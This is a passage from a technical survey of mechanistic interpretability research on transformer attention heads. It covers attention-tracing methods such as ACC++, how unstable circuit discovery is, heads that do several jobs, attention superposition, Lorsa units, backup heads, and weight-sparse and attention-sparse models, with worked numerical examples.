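The 2024 method explains a token's raw score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. A signal that raised every token's score by 3 would leave the attention pattern unchanged, yet it could account for much of the raw score.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that a head would not have attended to a token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. Their poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the token's score minus the average score of the other available tokens. If "Mary" scores 2 and every other token scores 0, Mary's relative attention is 2.

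This measure is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions from each singular direction and each earlier component. Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of directions that accounts for the total, and then do the same for components. Relative attention is always positive for a token that gets more than an even share of the weight. The exponential of such a token's score is above the average of the exponentials, which is never below the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must be above average.

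High relative attention doesn't guarantee a high attention weight. With scores of 3, 1 and −10, the second token's relative attention is 1 − (−3.5) = 4.5, but it gets only 12% of the weight. The very low third score raises the second token's relative attention, even though the first token gets most of the weight. A signal that lowers the third score further would therefore seem important, despite having no noticeable effect on attention.

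The 2025 method can also trace attention to the first token, which the 2024 version skipped. In GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B, Franco and Crovella found signals that direct heads to this attention sink.

### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which uses the softmax weight in place of relative attention. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has roughly 7,500 candidates on its query side, from about 118 earlier components and 64 directions.

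To rank the candidates, they scale all the scores from zero, which gives even attention, up to their real values and add up each candidate's effect on the weight along the way. They then remove candidates, starting with the highest ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object task, the threshold is 2.5 times an even share, or 0.17 at position 15. The removed candidates become edges, and the procedure repeats for the heads that sent them.

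They also handle rotary positions by applying the rotation to the stream vectors instead of using a different QK matrix for each distance, so each head needs only one decomposition.

The table shows average graph sizes per prompt for the 2025 method (ACC) and ACC++. In the greater-than task, the model must predict a later year than the one in the prompt, and in the pronoun task it must predict "he" or "she". A head apparently appears in a graph once for each pair of tokens it links, since GPT-2 small has fewer than 205 components.

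| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
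| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Most signals in the smaller graphs use a single direction. Removing these signals substantially changed performance on the indirect-object task, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect. Agreement with the reference circuits was about as good as the 2025 method's.

ACC++ finds a set of signals whose removal brings the attention weight below the threshold, but other signals may contribute just as much, so a smaller graph isn't necessarily more complete. Suppose four heads send the same signal and removing any two is enough. The graph will then contain two edges, and small differences in the ranking will determine which two.

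These traces explain where heads attend, so they cover Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. For example, they would miss what duplicate-token heads supply to the values of S-inhibition heads. An MLP can appear as a source in an ACC++ graph, but the trace stops there, so it doesn't show which heads caused the MLP's output.

Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest. The descriptions fit those texts significantly better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This shows that many signals have some consistent meaning, though the descriptions may be imprecise.

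### When singular vectors match features

The labels are meaningful only if a head's singular directions correspond to features that the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tests this in a small artificial model where the features are known. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one head had to attend whenever one feature was on the query side and another was on the key side. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value matched the two features.

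The paper also proves when a match should occur for a single pair of features. If x is the query-side feature, the trained head's query direction is proportional to Σ_X^(−1) x, where Σ_X is the sum of f f^T over all query-side features f. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, the query direction points exactly along x. Otherwise it tilts away from features that resemble x.

If there are only two features, 60 degrees apart, the formula gives a direction perpendicular to the second and 30 degrees from the first. This lets the head ignore the second feature, but the singular vector has a cosine of only 0.87 with the feature it detects.

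Matching several features at once is harder because singular vectors are always at right angles to each other. In a larger version with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, training moved the relevant features nearly at right angles to each other, and they all aligned with singular vectors. In a real model, many heads read the same stream, so the features may not be able to align with every head's singular vectors. The evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect. Their attention scores depend on a few singular directions, as alignment would predict. Singular vectors are therefore reasonable candidates for features, but each one still needs to be tested.

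### Prompt graphs and weight graphs

If an earlier head writes o_i at the query position, its effect on the later head's score through direction k is

σ_k (u_k^T o_i)(v_k^T x_j).

The weights determine σ_k, u_k and v_k and limit the directions in which o_i can point. The text determines how strongly the earlier head writes along u_k and whether any key has a component along v_k to match. A composition score depends only on the weights, so a prompt graph and a weight graph should agree best when the connection is broad and the text activates both heads. L4H11 and L5H5 on repeated text are a good example.

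| Case | Weight-based graph | Graph for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 to L5H5, on text without repetition | Edge | Probably no edge, since there is no earlier match to find |
| L8H6 to L9H9, through one or a few directions | May be missing, since the score averages over 64 | Edge on indirect-object sentences |
| L3H0 to L7H9, through values | Possible edge | Path patching can find it, attention tracing can't |
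| An earlier head that acts through an MLP | No edge needed | Path patching can find it, ACC++ stops at the MLP |
| A strong connection that is typical for its distance | Missing if the rule keeps only exceptional pairs | Edge if the text uses it |

If an edge appears only in the weight graph, the model may use it on other prompts. An edge that appears only in the prompt graph may be narrow or indirect, or it may come from an unusually strong output on that prompt.

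### The graph changes with the prompt

Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ graphs for indirect-object sentences with 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into two clear clusters according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which were smaller and corresponded to the wording.

Many heads in GPT-2 small received similar signals in both clusters, but L9H9 did not. When the right name came second, four heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 wrote the matching signal at the final token, and L9H9 attended to the name. When the right name came first, L9H9 used more general signals about sentence structure. This difference fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that L8H10 mainly passes on a name's position rather than its identity. The difference also means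 that the edge from L8H6 to L9H9 can carry different information in two sentences that seem to pose the same problem.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging edge scores over examples can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. In one of its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from a cluster of three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit didn't work on three-operand problems.

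*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. This avoids averaging, but the result depends on the share chosen. If half of the prompts use one mechanism and half use another, a 60% threshold removes every component that belongs to only one mechanism.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

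Even for a fixed set of prompts, the circuit a search returns may be one of many. Chen and colleagues trained a search on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. They required each circuit to do the task alone, with every other edge set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

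Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, even though the search penalised overlap. Across 20 runs, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas independent random sets would have had none in common. With only those 11 edges, the model still got over 90% of answers right. The circuits differ greatly but seem to share a small core.

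Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three edges, which gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. These edges form a path from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of L10H7 and on to the output. This is odd because L10H7 is a negative name mover and normally lowers Mary's logit.

This is probably because the test changes how L10H7 works. With no input to its queries or keys, the head gives every position the same score, so it attends to them all evenly. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to will lower John's more. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which L10H7 does not do in the full model.

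Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the full model uses a circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, but their results cast doubt on this. Removing the first circuit's edges leaves 93% of the second circuit in place, yet the remaining model gets only 46% of answers right. The second circuit works on its own, but apparently not alongside the rest of the model once the first is missing. The search makes this outcome more likely because it favours circuits whose removal ruins performance.

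Other search methods also give unstable results:

- With ACDC, changing the arbitrary order in which it considers heads within a layer produced circuits with 353 edges on average, of which only 174 appeared every time.
- With EAP, changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuit, and the overlap fell as the researchers kept more edges.
- With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34% when the search had to match the model's full set of predictions, but only 6% when it just had to choose the right name.

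The Edge Pruning result suggests that part of the problem is that the test is easy to pass. Suppose ten edges each add 0.4 to the logit difference. Any five of them give a difference of 2.0, which is enough to produce the right name, so there are 126 ways to split the ten into two successful circuits that share no edges. Only the complete set would pass a test that required the full difference of 4.0. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when contributions roughly add up and the right answer wins by some margin, a large model will have many different sets of edges that lead to the same answer.

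*Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) also reports several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and finds that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

A trained model can depend on particular heads even when the task could be implemented with different ones. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random starting points, and each version learned to retrieve a code word using different heads. In one version, removing the four heads he had identified lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

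## When a single head is the wrong unit

A path through a head graph is misleading if one of its heads does several unrelated jobs, because the path suggests that what enters that head affects what leaves it. The graph also has no single node to represent a job that several heads do together.

### A head with three jobs

An early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model work out the width of a line of text by attending from one newline token to an earlier one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a tool for browsing a head's attention across a wide range of texts and found that this head does two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

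The three behaviours could really be one if the head's weights treated the different tokens alike. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest, and looked at the directions in which each set varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each set. They treat this as a source of hypotheses, because the vectors can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect attention. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

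A head with varied attention may still have only one job. Another Haiku head picks out the right answer in multiple-choice questions but is also active in many other texts. Luger and colleagues think it probably does a single job, although they studied only a handful of examples. The head always copies content that the model has marked as relevant, and its key weights map the features active in different texts close together. A list of QK feature pairs would suggest many jobs, because those features are entirely different from text to text.

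It is hard to say how common heads with several jobs are. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. Excluding attention sinks, only 23% of the median head's attention went to its main operation, and 1,005 heads counted as diffuse. But many of the operations are defined by ranges of distance, so a head whose only job is to attend to the last verb would fall into several. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads fell almost entirely within one.

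The categories can also hide a head's separate jobs. Oskin counts newlines as sinks, and Haiku's line-width head attends to the previous token both for years and for two-part words, so by this method the head would appear to do one thing.

### False paths

Suppose head A counts characters, head B is the line-width head, and a later head C reads what B writes about years. Character-counting heads feed the line-width head in Haiku, but C is hypothetical. The graph has edges from A to B and from B to C, so it contains a path from A to C. But B uses A's output only at newlines, and C reads B's output only at years, so A's output doesn't reach C through B on any text.

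Composition scores can produce the same error. Suppose B reads direction 1 and writes it along direction 3, and reads direction 2 and writes it along direction 4, with equal strength. A writes only along direction 1, and C reads only direction 4. The composition score is 0.71 for both A to B and B to C, far above chance in a stream of 768 dimensions. But B writes A's information along direction 3, which C doesn't read.

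We can detect this by multiplying all three matrices. If R is C's reading matrix, the product R W_OV^B W_OV^A is zero here, although neither pairwise product is. This test only works when A's information passes through B's values. If A changes B's queries or keys, it changes B's attention, which can change everything B moves to that position. We then have to run the model, swap what A sends to B, and see whether what C receives from B changes.

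The number of false paths grows quickly. If B has three jobs, each with two sources and two readers, the graph has 6 × 6 = 36 paths through B, but only the 12 that connect a source and a reader of the same job are real. With two such heads in a row, only one path in nine would be real. B would also look like a hub, and a clustering algorithm might put its three unrelated groups of neighbours in one community.

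Graphs for a single prompt avoid some of these errors if they give a head a separate node for each pair of tokens it links, as ACC++ seems to. The newline and year behaviours then become different nodes, but merging the graphs from many prompts by head brings the false paths back.

A head can also be split by direction. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write the outputs of its different jobs along different directions, so later components can distinguish them without help from other heads. A neuron with several jobs writes along only one direction, so later components need other neurons to determine which job is active. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate independent computations within a head.

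### One job shared among heads

In attention superposition, a layer has more jobs than heads and spreads some of them over several heads. Suppose one head writes 1 unit each of features X and Y, while another writes 1 unit of X and −1 unit of Y. Together they write 2 units of X and no Y. Looking at either head alone would not reveal that their shared job is to write X. A later head that reads Y would have an edge from each of them, even though their contributions to Y cancel.

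*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model that learned to solve a task perfectly by combining the outputs of its two heads. In this task, the right information to copy from one token depends on other tokens.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each using its own mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to get the same error. The restricted features also linked apparently unrelated tokens more often.

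Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. A mix of heads is more flexible than a single head, so we would expect it to fit somewhat better anyway. A mix would also help if several heads did the same job and each was understandable alone, as with induction heads. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, set a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in several together. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

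Some jobs may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same overall error. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may have less in common.

### Separate representations, shared heads

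If a model keeps two kinds of information in separate parts of the residual stream, we might expect different heads to handle them. Researchers can test this with artificial data generated by several hidden processes at once, where a model has to track the state of each process to predict the next token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that models trained on such data come to represent the processes in orthogonal subspaces, although the subspaces overlap almost completely before training.

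*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) shows that the heads need not separate in the same way. The model updates a process correctly as long as the heads' contributions to that process's subspace have the correct sum, and many ways of dividing the work between heads give the same sum.

In the following invented example, two heads attend to tokens 1 and 2 and update subspaces X and Y. The multipliers show how each head's OV matrix scales what it moves within each subspace:

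| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Multiplier in X | Multiplier in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Head 2's attention | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Combined weight in X | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Combined weight in Y | 1.0 | 0.0 | | |

For token 1 in Y, the combined weight is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, so the update to Y depends only on token 1, although both heads also attend to token 2. A model with two specialised heads would perform the same computation but have a different head graph. One head would update X with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on tokens 1 and 2, and the other would update Y by attending only to token 1.

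The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, combines attention patterns with OV matrices to give the heads' joint contribution to a subspace. The bottom two rows of the table show the simplest case. In the trained models, some heads specialised in one process, some contributed jointly to one, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the data-generating process, the number of heads and the course of training.

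The method is harder to apply to a language model because we don't know the relevant subspaces in advance. However, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports a result that fits this picture. In language models, middle-layer heads vary considerably between training runs with different random starting points, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. The runs may divide similar work differently among their heads.

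### Replacing heads with smaller units

If heads mix jobs, we can try to replace them with units that each do one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which trains thousands of small heads to reproduce an attention layer's output:

1. Each unit reads one direction through its values and writes one direction, so its OV matrix has rank one.
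2. Units compute attention in the usual way, but groups of them share the same query and key weights.
3. At each token, only the most active units contribute to the output.
4. Training minimises the squared difference between their summed output and the original layer's.

| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Units active per token | Separate sets of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
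| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

He and colleagues found units that act like known types of head, including induction heads and name movers, but many are more specific. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes about equally from L5H0 and L5H7. For the sum 36 + 62, three Llama units retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

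To estimate how much the units are spread across heads, they counted how many original heads it took to supply 90% of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. That makes about half of the units shared, although the paper's main text gives about 25%. The count doesn't show that half of the model's jobs are in superposition, because a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head still counts as shared, and so does the "you" unit, even though both of its source heads perform induction.

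The replacement only approximates the layer's output. In tests of different starting weights, the units left 11% to 12% of the output's variance unexplained, and most units were inactive. We can't tell from the variance alone how much the unexplained part matters, since a small part of the output may determine a prediction.

The units are not especially simple on the query and key side either. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave the units fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads have. Luger and colleagues also object that, because each unit writes only one direction, the method has to split a broad job, such as copying any repeated word, into many units. The "you" unit may therefore be only one part of such a job.

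In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Q- or K-composition between units in the models they mainly studied, which is the main gap if the goal is a graph of connections. They did trace an induction circuit in a two-layer model after replacing both its attention and MLP layers.

### Backup heads and missed connections

The backup name movers are another case of several heads doing one job. In Gong and colleagues' run of the indirect-object task, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was then about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

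An ablation test of an edge can miss a real connection for the same reason. If we cut the edge from an S-inhibition head to L9H9 and look only at the logit difference, backup heads in layers 10 and 11 may make up for much of the loss. We can avoid this problem by measuring L9H9's attention, which later heads can't affect, or by holding the later heads at their original outputs.

The ranking described earlier, which Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation, orders heads by how much their ablation effect grows once other heads are gone. They measure the effect on the logits of all tokens, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities, so the method doesn't require knowing the right answer. Conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best importance score they computed on the intact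 model.

Co-activation did almost as well, at 93%, which is possible because the real backups are not fully dormant. Gong and colleagues also removed the top eight heads by co-activation along with the name movers, and compared the effect on the logit difference with that of removing the real backups. Eight random heads gave a closer match than the co-activation heads, and the heads from conditional co-ablation gave the closest match of the three.

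The method also worked in other models, though less decisively. Across eight of them, adding its selected induction heads to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads, but helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Researchers also must first choose which heads to remove, so the method can't find backups for a circuit that nobody has identified.

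### Why researchers still use heads

Heads have the advantage of being parts of the model itself. Their outputs add up exactly to the attention layer's output, apart from a constant bias, and everyone who studies GPT-2 small gets the same 144 nodes. A trained replacement only approximates the layer's output, and its units depend on choices such as how many to train. Bushnaq and colleagues add that learned dictionaries compute differently from the original network, which makes it hard to relate them to its weights or to predict what editing those weights will do. They don't think heads are the right units either. The pieces they found by splitting the weight matrices typically span several heads.

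Tan and colleagues defend using heads as units by citing the indirect-object circuit, where 26 heads in seven classes were enough to describe a multi-step computation. They also cite earlier work in which a few specialised heads contributed most to the model's performance and researchers could remove most of the others with little loss. This shows that heads can be useful units for a particular task, but not that each head has only one function, because sentences from one task don't show what a head does elsewhere.

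A reasonable compromise is to keep heads as nodes but record the directions and kinds of tokens involved in each edge. The edge from the character-counting head to the line-width head would be labeled "newlines", and the edge to the invented later head "years". Two edges that share a head would count as a path only if changing the head's input along one edge changes its output along the other.

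## Models trained to have few connections

The sparse graphs described so far come from ordinary models, where researchers discard weak edges with a threshold. The discarded connections still exist, and together they may do much of the work. Another option is to train a model in which most connections are absent, so that a missing edge corresponds to an exact zero. But "few connections" can mean three different things:

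| What is sparse | What is mostly zero | Does it depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Entries of the weight matrices | No |
| Attended positions | Links from a query position to a key position | Yes |
| Head-to-head edges | Routes from one head's output to another head | No for potential connections, yes for used ones |

### Training with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with the usual objective of predicting the next token, but added a step:

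1. Update all the weights as in normal training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, and gradually reduce the share of entries kept over the first half of training.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again later, because each update still applies to it. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of up to about 1.9 billion in total.

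The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, and gave every node a trainable on/off switch. A node is a neuron, one channel of a head (in its queries, keys or values), or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training data. They searched for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. An edge is a nonzero weight between two remaining nodes.

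At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall prediction loss. Making the sparse model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

### A circuit for closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and its only attention head is L10H82:

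| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channels 205 and 207 | Neurons 2790 and 863 in the first MLP, one for each kind of quote | 2 |
| The two neurons | Residual channels 985 and 460 | 4 |
| Channel 985 | A key channel of L10H82 | 1 |
| Channel 460 | A value channel of L10H82 | 1 |
| The value channel | Residual channel 83 | 1 |

Channel 985 is positive at any opening quote, while channel 460 is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. L10H82's query is effectively constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, where channel 985 is high. It copies the sign of channel 460 from that position to channel 83, which determines the type of closing quote. The 12 nodes include the query, and channels 985 and 460 each count twice because the MLP writes them and the head reads them.

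A head graph of this circuit would have one node and no edges. Two other circuits contain connections between heads. One tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. In it, L4H73 copies the variable's name to the position of the value assigned to it. When "current" appears again, L6H26 matches it with that name and copies the type. This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit.

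The circuit for closing nested lists uses Q-composition. L2H125 attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. It writes the average to residual channel 1249, which L4H80 reads through its query. If the average is high enough, L4H80 signals that the list needs two closing brackets.

If this account is correct, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake, even without any pruning. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

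A model with few nonzero weights can still have many connections between heads. Heads in most of these models are 16 dimensions wide, and the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. Suppose each of an earlier head's 16 value channels writes to four random residual channels, and each of a later head's 16 key channels reads from four. The two heads would then share 64 × 64 / 2,048 = 2 residual channels on average, and only about 13% of pairs would share none. Most pairs would have a potential connection, though a very narrow one whose weights researchers could list individually.

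*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the OpenAI work, says that sparse weights imply sparse circuits when the units are neurons and residual channels. This implication doesn't hold when the units are whole heads.

### Training an existing model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model and reduce the number of positions its heads attend to. They give every query-key link a gate that is either open or closed:

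1. The dot product of query and key sets the probability that the gate is open. A dot product of 3 gives 95%, and −5 gives 0.7%.
2. The head computes its softmax weights as usual, then multiplies each by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if it is closed.
3. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a target τ.

The training objective is

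max over λ > 0, min over the weights: (expected open gates) + λ (loss − τ).

λ shrinks when the loss is below the target, which gives the penalty on open gates more weight, and grows when the loss is above it, which gives prediction more weight.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
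| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo mostly kept its benchmark scores. A 64-token text has 2,080 permitted links per head, so 0.22% is between four and five links for the whole text. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, sparse and dense versions of Llama 3.2 1B each scored about 92% at retrieving a fact from the text.

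The attention sink largely disappeared as well. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token was mostly confined to the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 onwards. A head with gates can turn itself off by closing them all, so it doesn't need a sink.

Draye and colleagues then ranked heads by the effect of patching each one and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. For copying a sequence of letters, they had to keep 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

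The abstract describes these as edges connecting heads and MLPs, but the experiment ranks "attention edges", a term the paper uses elsewhere for links between positions. If it means the same here, much of the reduction is automatic, because over 99% of those links no longer exist. The smaller number of heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler.

### From "large" to "small"

Draye and colleagues also studied how attention connects features. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate each MLP's output with a sum of sparse features from that layer and earlier ones. They could then estimate how strongly one feature affects another and how much of that effect disappears when they block a particular query-key pair.

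For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, the model should predict "small". A group of features related to "large" at position 5 raises the logit of "small" at position 8. In the sparse GPT-2, five query-key pairs in late layers, each in a different head, carried 80% of this effect, while the original model needed more than 40 heads to carry the same share.

The five heads work in parallel, each reading from position 5 and writing directly to the final position. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determine the heads' keys, while features related to the quoted or bracketed text determine their queries. Across ten such graphs, accounting for 90% of the effect between two features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than in the original model, but only 3.4 times fewer heads.

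We can see from these five pairs which heads carry information from "large" to "small", but the pairs don't form a chain of heads. A head graph would also need edges from whichever earlier heads helped produce the "opposite" and "large" features.

### Why fewer links need not mean fewer head-to-head edges

A gate controls what a head moves between positions but does not limit which later heads can read the result. Even a head with a single open link writes to the residual stream, which every later head can read. The training penalises open gates but does not push the weight matrices toward sparsity, so almost every pair of heads should keep a nonzero composition score.

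Used connections should become rarer on any one text, because a head with no open links sends nothing, but they can still be numerous. V-composition needs a chain of two links, one for each head, and a pair of heads has 45,760 possible chains in a 64-token text. If 0.22% of links were open at random, each pair would have about 0.2 complete chains on average, or roughly 2,100 across GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs. Different links would be open on other texts, so a graph that combined many texts could still be dense.

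Real connections between heads are not random, and several heads in the sparse GPT-2 seem almost entirely inactive. We could measure how sparse its head graph is by running path patching between heads in both versions of the model and counting the connections used on each text.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

We need to know whether pruning finds the circuit that a sparse model uses before we ask whether sparse models resemble ordinary ones. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Its author trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third.

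The author then pruned the model for a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time, whereas choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Learning the nonsense task would not have helped the model during training, so the pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts with other purposes.

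Pruning can also remove the attention that a circuit is supposed to explain. In the "he" or "she" task, L1H7 attends strongly to the name in the full model. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends evenly to every token and relies on values that are large only at names.

Another test used sentences about two people, where the correct pronoun matches the first person's gender. The author pruned only on sentences in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

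These experiments set removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues use averages instead, which the author thinks might have given more faithful circuits here. Layer normalisation may also have made the circuits less faithful, by magnifying what remains after pruning. Holding the normalisation fixed made the circuits much larger, but it improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in only one of two models. In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on splitting weight matrices into parts recommends removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

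The objection weakens the 16-fold figure more than it weakens the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand. They used their account of list closing to correctly predict errors in the unpruned model, which would be unlikely to work if the account described an artefact of pruning. They also found that removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged performance. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* avoids the problem differently, by trying to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of one task.

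### Do ordinary models work the same way?

Gao and colleagues report that the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models with different random starting points. But some tokens are hard for any model, so the high correlation is only weak evidence that sparse and dense models share mechanisms.

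A more direct test used bridges, which are trained maps between the activations of a dense model and a sparse model at each layer. The researchers trained a sparse model and its bridges together so that a forward pass could start in one model and finish in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results suggest that both models represent some of the same information, but not that their heads are connected in the same way.

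Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after sparse post-training. The most important heads for a task overlapped by 40% to 50%. They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 144 would overlap by 14% on average, and two lists of 60 by 42%. The strongest attention links overlapped by only 5% to 10%, against 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say that they never meant to preserve the original circuits, and that training reorganises the computation. Researchers therefore still have to test whether a circuit found in the sparse version also exists in the original model.

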